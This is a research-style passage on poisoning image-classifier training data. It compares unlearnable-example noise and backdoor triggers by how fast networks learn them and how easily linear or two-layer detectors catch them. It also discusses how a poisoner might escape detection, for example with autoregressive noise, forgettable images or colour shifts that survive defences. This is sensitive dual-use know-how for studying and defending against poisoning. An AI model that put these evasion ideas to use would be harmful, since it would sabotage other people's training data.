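Making the perturbations smaller is a poor way to evade detection, because some poisons would lose their effect well before they became hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier still fitted 93.15% of images with error-minimising noise when the limit was 2/255, and 76.63% at 1/255. Sixteen-region noise stayed above the 70% detection threshold at 2/255 and fell just below it, to 67.85%, at 1/255. But halving the usual limit to 4/255 makes per-pixel noise harmless to a ResNet-18 and greatly weakens four-region noise.

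The poisoner gives up much less by changing the form of the perturbation. A linear classifier cannot detect autoregressive noise, and the noise survives projection, but it still leaves a ResNet-18 with less than 20% accuracy. The main drawback for the poisoner is that a victim with clean validation images can stop training early and keep about 66% accuracy. A two-layer network does detect this noise, so the poisoner would still need a pattern that escapes a slightly stronger test.

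The backdoor attacks that networks learned more slowly were often just as strong, although Li and colleagues argue that stronger attacks are learned faster. Of the three they name as slower than the rest, two still succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defence. One of these used a faint wave pattern, and the other was optimised to alter the network's internal features. Slower learning didn't protect the three attacks from Anti-Backdoor Learning, which reduced their success rates to below 0.1%, a better result than it achieved against several faster attacks. The network learned them more slowly than other triggers but still sooner than the clean images.

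Slow learning may weaken an attack more when the poisoner controls fewer images. When 1% of the data carried triggers instead of 10%, the wave pattern's success rate fell from 99.46% to 62.13%, while the fixed patch still succeeded 99.52% of the time. But an attack that was not among the slow ones fell even further, to 54.39%. Both attacks that weakened leave the labels correct, which could explain the drop just as well as slow learning.

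A poisoner can also choose which images carry the trigger. Xia and colleagues needed fewer poisoned images for their backdoor when they chose images that the network tended to forget. So images that are harder to learn can be more useful to the poisoner. A detector based on low loss would probably catch the redundant images first and miss some of the most useful ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might keep the loss on triggered images high, but they didn't know how to do this without controlling the training.

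Recent poisons for whole datasets are designed more to survive removal than to be learned slowly. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a perturbation of the usual kind with a separate shift in each class's red, green and blue levels. A defence that removes fine detail leaves the colour shift in place, and one that corrects colour leaves the perturbation. The paper reports that, across seven defences, networks trained on this poison have lower average test accuracy than those trained on 12 earlier poisons. Both parts are still shortcuts that a network should learn easily, so a victim may be able to detect such a poison without being able to remove it.

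The poisons in all these comparisons differ in more than learning speed. The neural tangent attack allows a cleaner test because its setting $t$ controls how far into training the poison is meant to act. Running the linear and two-layer tests on poisons made for several values of $t$ would take little computation. It would show whether the poisons meant to act later, which do less harm to a ResNet-18, are also harder to detect.
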